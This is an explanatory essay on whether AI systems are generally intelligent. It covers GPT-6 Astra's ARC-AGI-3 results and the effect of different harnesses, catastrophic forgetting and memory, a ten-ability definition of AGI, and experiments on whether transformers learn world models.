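ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

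When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score by any leading model was about 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that ARC Prize's testing software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

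The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features keep its hidden reasoning between actions and condense long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games, which developers can't see in advance.

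| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

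Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that same harness, which is still a very large improvement in about two months.

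The Provider Adapter lets Astra continue from its own earlier thinking, as people do without effort, and gives it no information about the games, so it seems reasonable to credit the higher score to Astra. Other harnesses contribute more. Zeng and colleagues supplied a general method for learning a game, though not the rules of any particular one. Their software has a model write the rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything seen so far, and then use it to plan moves. They reported a score of 99% with two Claude models, but this was on the public games, ARC Prize did not verify it, and they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

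ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Participants attempted about nine games each, which comes to $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. People could solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the gameplay records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games, and it acknowledged that it was wrong.

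### What the scores mean on Chollet's definition

ARC Prize called Astra's results a step change in what leading models can do, but did not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a narrow range of skills. The games also have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. Chollet reviewed this assessment before ARC Prize published it, so it probably reflects his current view better than his older remarks do.

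François Chollet once said on a podcast that large language models were a dead end on the way to general intelligence. Afifi-Sabet repeats this in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* and adds that no language model has come close to succeeding on Chollet's benchmark. Astra's scores contradict the claim about the benchmark. They also make Chollet's remark much harder to defend, though they don't directly refute it, since ARC Prize thinks a gap remains.

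The scores are also an incomplete measure of intelligence as Chollet defined it, because counting actions measures the experience Astra gains within a game but not the knowledge it brings. In 2019, Chollet wrote that nobody should use a test like this on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes, and a model trained on a great deal of text about games and programming very likely has such priors. His formula hardly penalises irrelevant knowledge, so the main thing missing from the scores is how much of Astra's training helps with these particular games.

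An unverified experiment by the software company Agno shows how much prior knowledge can raise a score. A small Gemini model scored 37 on ARC-AGI-3 games by itself and 96 when it started with notes that GPT-5.6 had written about what it had learned. The small model hadn't become better at learning between the two runs, so under Chollet's definition the extra skill came from the notes.

### The data gap between people and models

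Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from about 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Models trained on a human-sized amount of text have a much less impressive command of language.

Any set of examples fits many possible rules, as the red and blue squares did, so every learner needs inductive biases, which lead it to prefer some rules to others. Griffiths and colleagues imagine learners who are told that "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string. One might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid because it continues along the number line, while another might guess "3,4 -> 3" because it ends the same way as the original. A learner whose biases suit the subject needs fewer examples to find the right rule, so the data gap is evidence that an untrained transformer lacks some biases that people have. Babies,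 for instance, seem inclined from the start to track objects and look for causes.

Griffiths and colleagues argue that pre-training can supply the biases that help a network learn from few examples, so developers don't necessarily have to build them into the architecture. They also argue that a pre-trained network may learn very differently from an untrained one. This would explain how a model that needed trillions of words to learn English can pick up an invented pattern from two examples in its prompt.

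Evolution may have given people some of what models get from pre-training. Chollet accepted that we inherit useful assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space. But he argued that natural selection passes information into genes very slowly, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time, so people can't have inherited anything like the contents of a library. The word counts also leave out everything children see and touch, and models learn far more facts and languages than any child does. Allowing for all this would narrow the gap, but probably not close it.

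### Whether slow learning makes an ability less intelligent

Suppose two physics students can solve the same problems and are equally good at explaining their methods and handling new questions, but one took a year to reach that level and the other took ten. It would be strange to call the slower student's grasp of physics less intelligent now. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker has always thought of intelligence as a capacity rather than a process. The other doubts that our ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of it.

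If two students start with the same knowledge, the one who learns more slowly is less intelligent by Chollet's definition. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) adopts this definition and likewise concludes that an agent can perform a complex skill without being particularly intelligent. Chollet's reason was that intelligence is a property of the learning process that produces a skill.

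This reply has limited force against someone who uses the word "intelligence" differently. Chollet said he was offering a definition that would be useful for research, not the one true definition. But how a system learned is useful evidence even for people who reject his definition. If the slower student took ten years because they memorised every type of problem separately, a new type of problem would reveal the difference between the two students. The example ruled this out by assuming that both students handle new questions equally well, but we usually don't know how well an AI system handles them.

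Pre-trained models also make it harder to say which system Chollet's definition applies to. In his terms, the training procedure is the intelligent system, and the trained network is the skill program it produces. A training procedure that needs trillions of words is a very inefficient learner. But the trained model can then learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people, so it is also a learner, and a quick one on this task.

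Chollet held that a system's strategies for learning are part of its intelligence, and that a test should control for its knowledge of the world. He admitted that the line between the two is partly subjective. Astra's efficiency on the games reflects intelligence in his sense if pre-training gave it better ways to explore and form hypotheses. But pre-training may instead have made it familiar with many similar games, which would account for much of that efficiency. The semi-private games are hidden from developers, but outsiders don't know how closely the training data resembled them.

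## Retaining what is learned after training

GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people, but it kept nothing from them afterwards. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says the learning "dies with the run". A person who learns a game can usually still play it the next day. Many researchers think current systems lack continual learning, the ability to acquire new knowledge or skills over time while keeping both the new and the old.

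### Where a new fact is stored

If you tell a chatbot that Anna is allergic to walnuts, the sentence goes into its context window, the text the model can read at one time. While the sentence is there, the model can use attention to retrieve it on every forward pass, so it can suggest a cake without walnuts. The sentence leaves the window when the conversation ends, or earlier if the conversation gets too long and the software running the model drops the oldest text.

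The harness can also save the fact in an external store, such as a file or a database. In a later conversation, it searches the store for entries related to the prompt and adds them to the context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The entry lasts until somebody deletes it, but it only has an effect if the harness finds it. If you ask for a birthday cake for Anna, a search for her name will probably find the entry, but a search may miss it if you ask for a dessert for the whole office.

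A fact from a conversation can enter the model's weights only if the developer later trains on that conversation, and even then one sentence among trillions of tokens may have little effect. The model can use knowledge in its weights without searching for it, but further training can overwrite that knowledge.

Developers keep a model's weights fixed partly by choice, since software could run a training step after every conversation. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says in the company's article *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust models partly because their weights stay the same. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users, and tests run before its release might no longer apply. New training could also damage what the model already knows.

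### Catastrophic forgetting

Consider a model with a single weight, w, and the output y = wx. In task A, the right output for x = 1 is 1, so w = 1 solves it. In task B, the right output for the same input is −1, so w = −1 solves it. If the model learns A first, training it fully on B moves w from 1 to −1. The model then outputs −1 on task A, so its squared error there rises from 0 to (−1 − 1)², or 4.

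No value of w solves both tasks, so this model could not learn the second without forgetting the first. But a model can also forget a task when some setting of its weights would solve both. Suppose a model has two weights and two inputs, with y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has the inputs (1, 0) and the correct output 1, while task B has the inputs (1, 1) and the correct output −1. Weights of 1 and 0 solve A. Training on B then lowers both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, until they reach 0 and −1. The model now solves B but outputs 0 on A, even though weights of 1 and −2 would have solved both.

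Researchers call a sudden and severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, they first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. People forget more gradually. The article attributes this to a division of labour in the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex learns slowly.

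*TFGN* (2026) cites a study that trained leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on sequences of four to six new tasks. The models' capabilities fell by about 15–32%. The loss was 32% when the tasks had little in common, 18% when they were moderately similar and 25% when they were very similar, so similarity alone doesn't predict the loss. The study also reported severe disruption in 15–23% of attention heads in the lower layers. That figure probably can't cover all the models, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of closed ones. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore looks for forgetting in closed models' behaviour and examines internal changes only in models with public weights.

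### Ways to reduce forgetting

Replay mixes old training data with the new. In the two-weight example, training on B pushes the first weight down and training on A pushes it back up. The second weight keeps falling until the weights settle at 1 and −2. With only one weight, equal amounts of A and B would leave it at 0, with a squared error of 1 on each task. Replay needs the old data or a substitute for it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) studies replay with text the model generates itself, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites FOREVER, a method that bases replay on a forgetting curve.

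Another approach penalises changes to important weights. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which IBM traces to a 2017 paper by DeepMind. After training on task A, the software estimates each weight's importance, meaning how strongly A's loss depends on it. During training on B, it adds a penalty for each weight equal to that importance multiplied by the square of how far the weight has moved. In the two-weight example, the second weight has no importance for A because its input there is 0. The penalty holds the first weight at 1 and leaves the second free to move to −2. The method leaves fewer weights free to change when nearly every weight matters to some earlier task.

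Developers can also keep the old weights fixed and add new ones. A LoRA adapter, for example, is a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model, and switching it off restores the original model exactly. But a system with many adapters has to choose the right one for each input, and *TFGN* points out that the part that makes this choice has to keep learning too. Retrieval avoids the problem by not training the model at all, but the system then depends on how well the search works.

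*TFGN* reports almost no forgetting with a new method that changes the architecture and uses no replay. A model with 8 billion weights went through three phases of further pre-training on about a billion tokens each. Its backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier material after training on later material, was −0.007, where 0 would mean no change. This is promising, but the result comes from the method's own developers, and each phase was tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in ordinary pre-training. *TFGN* also warns against comparing this result directly with the losses of 15–32%, which came from a different kind of training.

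### Memories that change while the model runs

Some newer architectures update some of their weights as they process text. Titans, a family of designs from Google, includes a small network that serves as a memory. For each piece of text, this network predicts a value from a key, both similar to those used in attention, and updates its weights to reduce the error. Surprising text produces larger errors and therefore larger updates.

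Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) extends this to a system whose parts update at different rates. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones capture more stable patterns, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. According to IBM, Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer and was more accurate on common-sense reasoning tests. Hope and Titans also beat two other recent designs, Mamba 2 and TTT, at finding a particular item in a long text.

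Finding an item in a long text tests memory within one input, which is much easier than keeping a skill through months of other work. Goodhart likewise thinks the results don't solve forgetting, though they suggest that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce it. Changes to memory also outlast the session only if the software saves them. *Nested Learning* itself treats forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to make room for new information. People presumably forget for the same reason, so requiring a general intelligence to forget nothing would be unreasonable.

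A learner also has to decide what is worth learning. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* describes a March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. They point out that engineers make this decision for current AI systems by collecting the data and designing the training. Toddlers choose what to attend to and switch between watching others and trying things themselves. The researchers propose a separate control system, which none of the remedies for forgetting includes, to manage learning in a similar way.

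### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to score memory as part of general intelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities at up to 10 points each, for a total of 100. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

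| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The retrieval score covers how fluently and accurately a model recalls what it already knows, while the storage tests cover whether it retains new information. In one test, the model reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, it learns an invented cipher and later encrypts a message when given only the cipher's name. Every storage test takes place in a new session with external tools switched off.

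A model with fixed weights can't pass these tests except by luck, because the new session starts with an empty context window and the rules don't allow a database. The models therefore score zero because of how developers deploy them, and GPT-5's improvements in other areas could not have changed that. The published scores stop at GPT-5, but any 2026 model with fixed weights would also score zero under these rules.

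Hendrycks and colleagues exclude tools because they consider long context windows and retrieval "capability contortions" that use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. They argue that filling the context window is expensive and ultimately fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Anthropic's eight-day operating-system project is some evidence against this, but it used many agents and doesn't show much about whether one agent can learn a job over months.

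A post on the forum LessWrong, *a bad definition of agi*, asks why chain of thought isn't a contortion too, since it uses a model's skill at writing to make up for a weakness in logic. GPT-5 would have used chain of thought for some of its answers. This is a good objection. One could reply that a model writes its own chain of thought, while a database may contain other people's work, but that would only justify excluding notes the model didn't write.

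### Whether every ability should count equally

Because the ten scores count equally toward the total, a system that cannot store anything new can still score 90 out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this. They say such a system would have "a form of 'amnesia'" and recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) replaces the ordinary average with a range of averages that penalize low scores increasingly heavily. For example, scores of 100 and 0 have an ordinary average of 50, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0. Averaged over the whole range, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% (in the version of the scores Fourati used) to 24%. These figures depend on an arbitrary choice of the tiny positive number that replaces zeros so that a single zero doesn't make the whole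 score zero. Fourati's choice gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but using 1% would raise it to about 39%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that a system that retains nothing lacks something essential to intelligence, whereas a slow one can still learn. Reynolds would give more weight to abilities that are more central to human intelligence. But the paper's example weights, which draw on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, give memory storage only 7%. With these weights, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 64. Human data may be a poor guide here because nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can store new memories, and statistics about how people differ can't show how much they rely on an ability they almost all have.

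Reynolds also proposes teaching a system something and testing it again in later sessions without outside support. This test would measure retention directly, though it too assumes that outside support doesn't count.

### People with severe amnesia

Some people have lost most of their ability to form new memories. *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., who lost almost all of his hippocampus on both sides after a motorcycle accident in 1981. His overall intellectual ability, language, working memory and executive function (which includes planning and self-control) remained intact, and he kept much of the general knowledge he had acquired before the accident. *Observations on Working Psychoanalytically with a Profoundly Amnesic Patient* reports that another patient, JL, had an IQ of 89 and normal working memory but could recall very little of a story after a delay.

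It would be very odd to say that K.C. had no general intelligence, and this is strong evidence that a system can be generally intelligent at a given moment without being able to store new facts. But it doesn't show that storage is unimportant. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a PhD student who had a verbal IQ of 116 after an illness damaged his hippocampus but had to abandon his degree because of his poor memory. *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* states that people with amnesia usually need help in daily life.

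The comparison with AI is also imperfect because no patient has lost all lasting learning and nothing else. People with amnesia perform normally or nearly normally on some tests of implicit learning, which is learning without conscious recall, according to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*. They therefore retain a kind of lasting learning that a model with fixed weights lacks. The damage can also affect more than storage. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* cites evidence that the hippocampus contributes to attention, perception and spatial thinking.

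K.C. could reason because he had spent decades learning before his accident. A baby who retained nothing would never acquire a language. Minds like ours therefore need lasting learning at some stage, but a language model gets the equivalent from pre-training. Its lack of lasting learning after that matters most for work that builds on earlier results over months, such as a PhD. If general intelligence means the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks, a system that could not do such work would not have it.

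### Notes as a substitute for changed weights

Many people with poor memories manage by keeping diaries, and a model's harness can keep one for the model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that this is enough. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) summarises his analogy, in which a child tries to play a saxophone piece and fails, and then a new child tries with only written notes about what went wrong. In the analogy, no child becomes a saxophonist, however many take a turn.

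The analogy works because playing the saxophone depends on practised movements that are hard to put into words. Notes are much better at preserving an address or a company's rules for formatting a balance sheet. A language model can also follow far longer instructions than a child can, and it already has many skills it can apply when notes describe what to do. In Agno's unverified experiment, another model's notes greatly raised a small model's score, which suggests that a system can gain a lot without any change to its weights.

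Notes help least when the system doesn't detect that it needs them. An experienced editor notices that a paragraph is wrong without looking up a rule, because years of practice have changed how she reads. A model with the same lessons in a database must first retrieve the relevant one, and the paragraph may contain nothing that the search would match. Putting every lesson in the context window avoids the search, but the window is limited, and the model must process all the lessons again in each session.

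Whether a memory is stored in weights or in a file should not matter for general intelligence, provided the system can find the memory, apply it to new cases and correct it when it is wrong. A fair test would let a system keep its own notes while doing a job for several months, and check whether it improved as a person would. Removing the notes would then show how much of the improvement depended on them.

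## Representing how the world works

A world model is an internal representation of the state of some domain and of how that state changes. Without one, a system could remember every move of a chess game and still not know where the pieces are. In its simplest form, a world model is a set of states plus a rule that gives the next state for each state and action. For noughts and crosses, the states are the possible grids, and the rule is that a move adds a mark to an empty square. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers also use the term for learned simulators and for models that generate future observations and actions together. People who disagree about whether a system has a world model may therefore mean different things by the term.

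### Two orders of moves, one board

Accurate prediction doesn't require a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simplified game of Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only rule is that nobody can use a full column, so the state is the number of discs in each column. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but if the board has 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

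Vafa and colleagues therefore compare what a system allows after different sequences of moves. Suppose one game starts with columns 3 and 5, and another with columns 5 and 3. Both lead to the same board, so a system that tracks the board must allow the same continuations after each. It must also distinguish different boards. On a board with two rows, column 3 is full after the moves 3, 3 but not after 3, 5. The random program treats all games alike, so it handles the reordered moves correctly but still allows moves in the full column.

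### Othello-GPT

The best-known early evidence that a network can learn a world model from sequences alone came from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves. The researchers also trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out the position of the discs from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it succeeded.

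A probe can find information that a network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity so that the probe would decode a different board, for instance one with a disc's colour reversed. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it used the representation to predict moves.

How well these networks represent the board depends on their training data. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two of them. The one trained on computer-generated games did well both at recognising when different openings led to the same board and at telling different boards apart. The one trained on championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that led to the same board. Forcing unexpected moves on the networks had little effect on the first network's games but immediately ruined the championship network's.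 Good players avoid most legal moves, so training on championship games probably did little to teach the network what happens after those moves.

A network might also represent the board without using it in a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1 and training a network further on 100 labelled examples. The researchers then checked whether the network gave the same label to other move orders that led to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer pre-trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer without that pre-training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pre-training on a dataset of 20 million games gave no advantage here. When the researchers trained networks to output the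 whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The networks seem to have learned as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The 2024 study also tested whether transformers could learn a street map from directions. Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and generated routes between real taxi pickup and dropoff points. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and another from 91 million random walks through the streets.

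Nearly 100% of the turns both models predicted were legal. The shortest-route model found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places, and a probe could identify the current intersection from the model's internal activity 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, the model allowed the same continuations only 10% of the time. The random-walk model did so 50% of the time, although it was almost perfect at telling different situations apart. The random-walk model is the fairer test of whether a network can learn a map, because any legal turn could appear in its training data, whereas training only on shortest routes rewards a model for ignoring legal turns that waste time.

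Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Random mistakes alone couldn't explain this, because adding them to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map.

The missing map mattered when the researchers forced the models to take detours. When 1% of turns were random detours, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were detours. So a model can handle unexpected situations well even if its map is far from coherent, as long as its training included enough unusual ones.

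People's maps are often incoherent too. In 1978, the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to think San Diego is west of Reno, because most of California is west of Nevada. San Diego is in fact east of Reno. Requiring a general intelligence to have a flawless map would be unreasonable, but a person who knew Manhattan well would probably cope with a closed street.

### Planets and the law of gravity

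Predicting planets' positions is easier than understanding why they move as they do. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer would make the same advance. They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

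The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy if it already represented Newton's law, but it did badly. They also used software that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions, and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is a mass. A comparison method that started with the true state of each system, including masses and distances, recovered Newton's law every time.

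The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a light planet's orbit barely depends on its mass, so even Newton could not have worked out the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling the forces in one experiment and supplying two known forces for each test orbit in another. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula it implied was still wrong.

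*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) replies that the original model's set-up was to blame. That model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so before training it had no information about which bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues instead gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that the models learned to recover from small errors.

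What these models learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. With 100 positions, the dimensions of the ellipse could be read off almost perfectly from their internal activity (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, the force could be read off better than the ellipse, and its score rose to about 0.999. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's speed and direction, but a model given only two can't fit an ellipse to a long history.

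This shows that transformers can represent forces, but the conditions were narrow. Every planet in the simplified data orbited a sun of the same mass, so the force depended only on where the planet was. The researchers relied on probes, which don't show that a model would use the force in a new task. A language model that could see only two tokens would also be useless. The models with longer histories predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. An ellipse and a position on it are also a kind of world model, but a much less useful one for anything other than orbits.

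### Tests on larger models

These experiments used small networks, each trained on one kind of sequence. They show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent world model, and that varied data helps produce one. They didn't test what a language model learns from trillions of tokens about many subjects, where the same facts matter for many different predictions.

Some evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. In the 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them as equivalent only 21% of the time.

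Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internal representations of larger models, including CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. A prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being added, removed or moved, and ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". If CodeLlama updated a representation of all the boxes as it read, a probe at the last word should have been able to locate every object. Probes for the location of each mentioned object were right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box named at the end of the prompt were right almost 90% of the time (chance was about 50%).

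The model therefore seems to gather the relevant facts only once the prompt specifies which box matters. When an object was removed from a box, the model tagged the object as removed, which made it less likely to name that object for any box. This could cause an error if, for example, someone removed a key from one box while another key remained in a different box. Tang and colleagues confirmed that the mechanism caused several kinds of error.

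Looking up facts when needed isn't necessarily a defect. You might not keep track of everyone's drinks at a party, but you could still work out who has the last beer by thinking back over the evening. A system that always reconstructed the state correctly would treat two histories alike if they led to the same state, even if it never kept a running record. The weakness of these models is that they reconstruct the state unreliably. They also had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought where they could have updated the contents of each box.

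Reasoning helps less than one might expect on very long inputs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) groups problems by the mathematical structure of the changes a model must track. Leading models did well on the two easier groups but fell to chance on the two harder ones when the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The harder groups include problems in which every change matters, such as tracking a switch that someone flips thousands of times. Formatting also made a large difference, so the benchmark presents each problem in six formats and counts a model's best result.

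Less artificial tests have found problems too. *World Agent* (2026) asked eight models to keep a simulated world running by working out the consequences of events. Every model was weakest at checking which events caused which, and scores fell as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), describes a test in which leading models were near chance at predicting the results of several physical actions in a row, while people remained highly accurate. The survey also finds that models trained to predict a particular environment do much better than models that only receive instructions, which suggests that at least part of the weakness comes from training, not architecture.

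### The theorem about general agents

In the early 1990s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot could act intelligently by responding directly to its surroundings, because the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently general agent can't work this way without learning something about how the world changes. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, somebody could reconstruct an approximate world model from its behaviour.

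In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens 70% of the time. Its goal is either to press a red button and then have the door open at most 50 times in 100 pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than 50 times. A competent robot presses the blue button. If the threshold is 90 instead of 50, it presses the red one. An observer can vary the threshold to find where the robot switches, which will be around 70, and so estimate the probability that a push opens the door. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole transition rule.

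The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and choose its actions without randomness. Its chance of achieving any goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Under these assumptions, the error in the reconstructed probability of a transition is at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where p is the true probability.

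If an agent is always at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, for goals with up to 101 sub-goals, then the error in its world model for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is at most √(0.5 / 50), or 0.1. With 10,001 sub-goals, the limit falls to 0.01. The limit allows larger relative errors for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, the limit for 101 sub-goals is about 0.006, six times the true probability, so the agent might know almost nothing about the danger. An agent that only has to achieve immediate goals needn't contain a world model at all.

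Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. It recovered fairly accurate transition rules even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. It holds even for an agent that can't tell any states apart, because the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, the agent might not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

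Real agents are unlikely to be competent at every goal the theorem requires. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent falls short, its behaviour can fit worlds with different transition rules, so nobody can be sure of recovering every transition accurately. It suggests that real agents are close to optimal mainly at decisive points, such as a bottleneck that every route passes through, and that only those parts of the world model can be recovered with a strong guarantee of accuracy.

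The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the world's rules, but not that the agent represents those rules internally or uses them to plan. A giant table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, just as Block's machine satisfies the neo-Turing Test conception. A defender of Brooks could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that intelligence needs an explicit model. However, the theorem does rule out training a general agent without it learning, in some form, how its world works.

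### Predicting representations instead of tokens

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks changing what a system predicts is a better way for it to learn a world model. A language model has to predict the exact next token, and a similar model for video might have to predict every pixel. If a cup is about to fall off a table while leaves move outside the window, most of the pixels that are hard to predict belong to the leaves. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, is meant to learn about the cup and ignore the leaves.

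Training starts by hiding part of a video clip. A network called an encoder turns the visible part into vectors, and a second encoder does the same for the hidden part. A third network, the predictor, uses the vectors for the visible part to predict those for the hidden part. The loss is the distance between the predicted vectors and the actual ones, so the system never has to reproduce pixels and can leave out details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree without increasing the loss.

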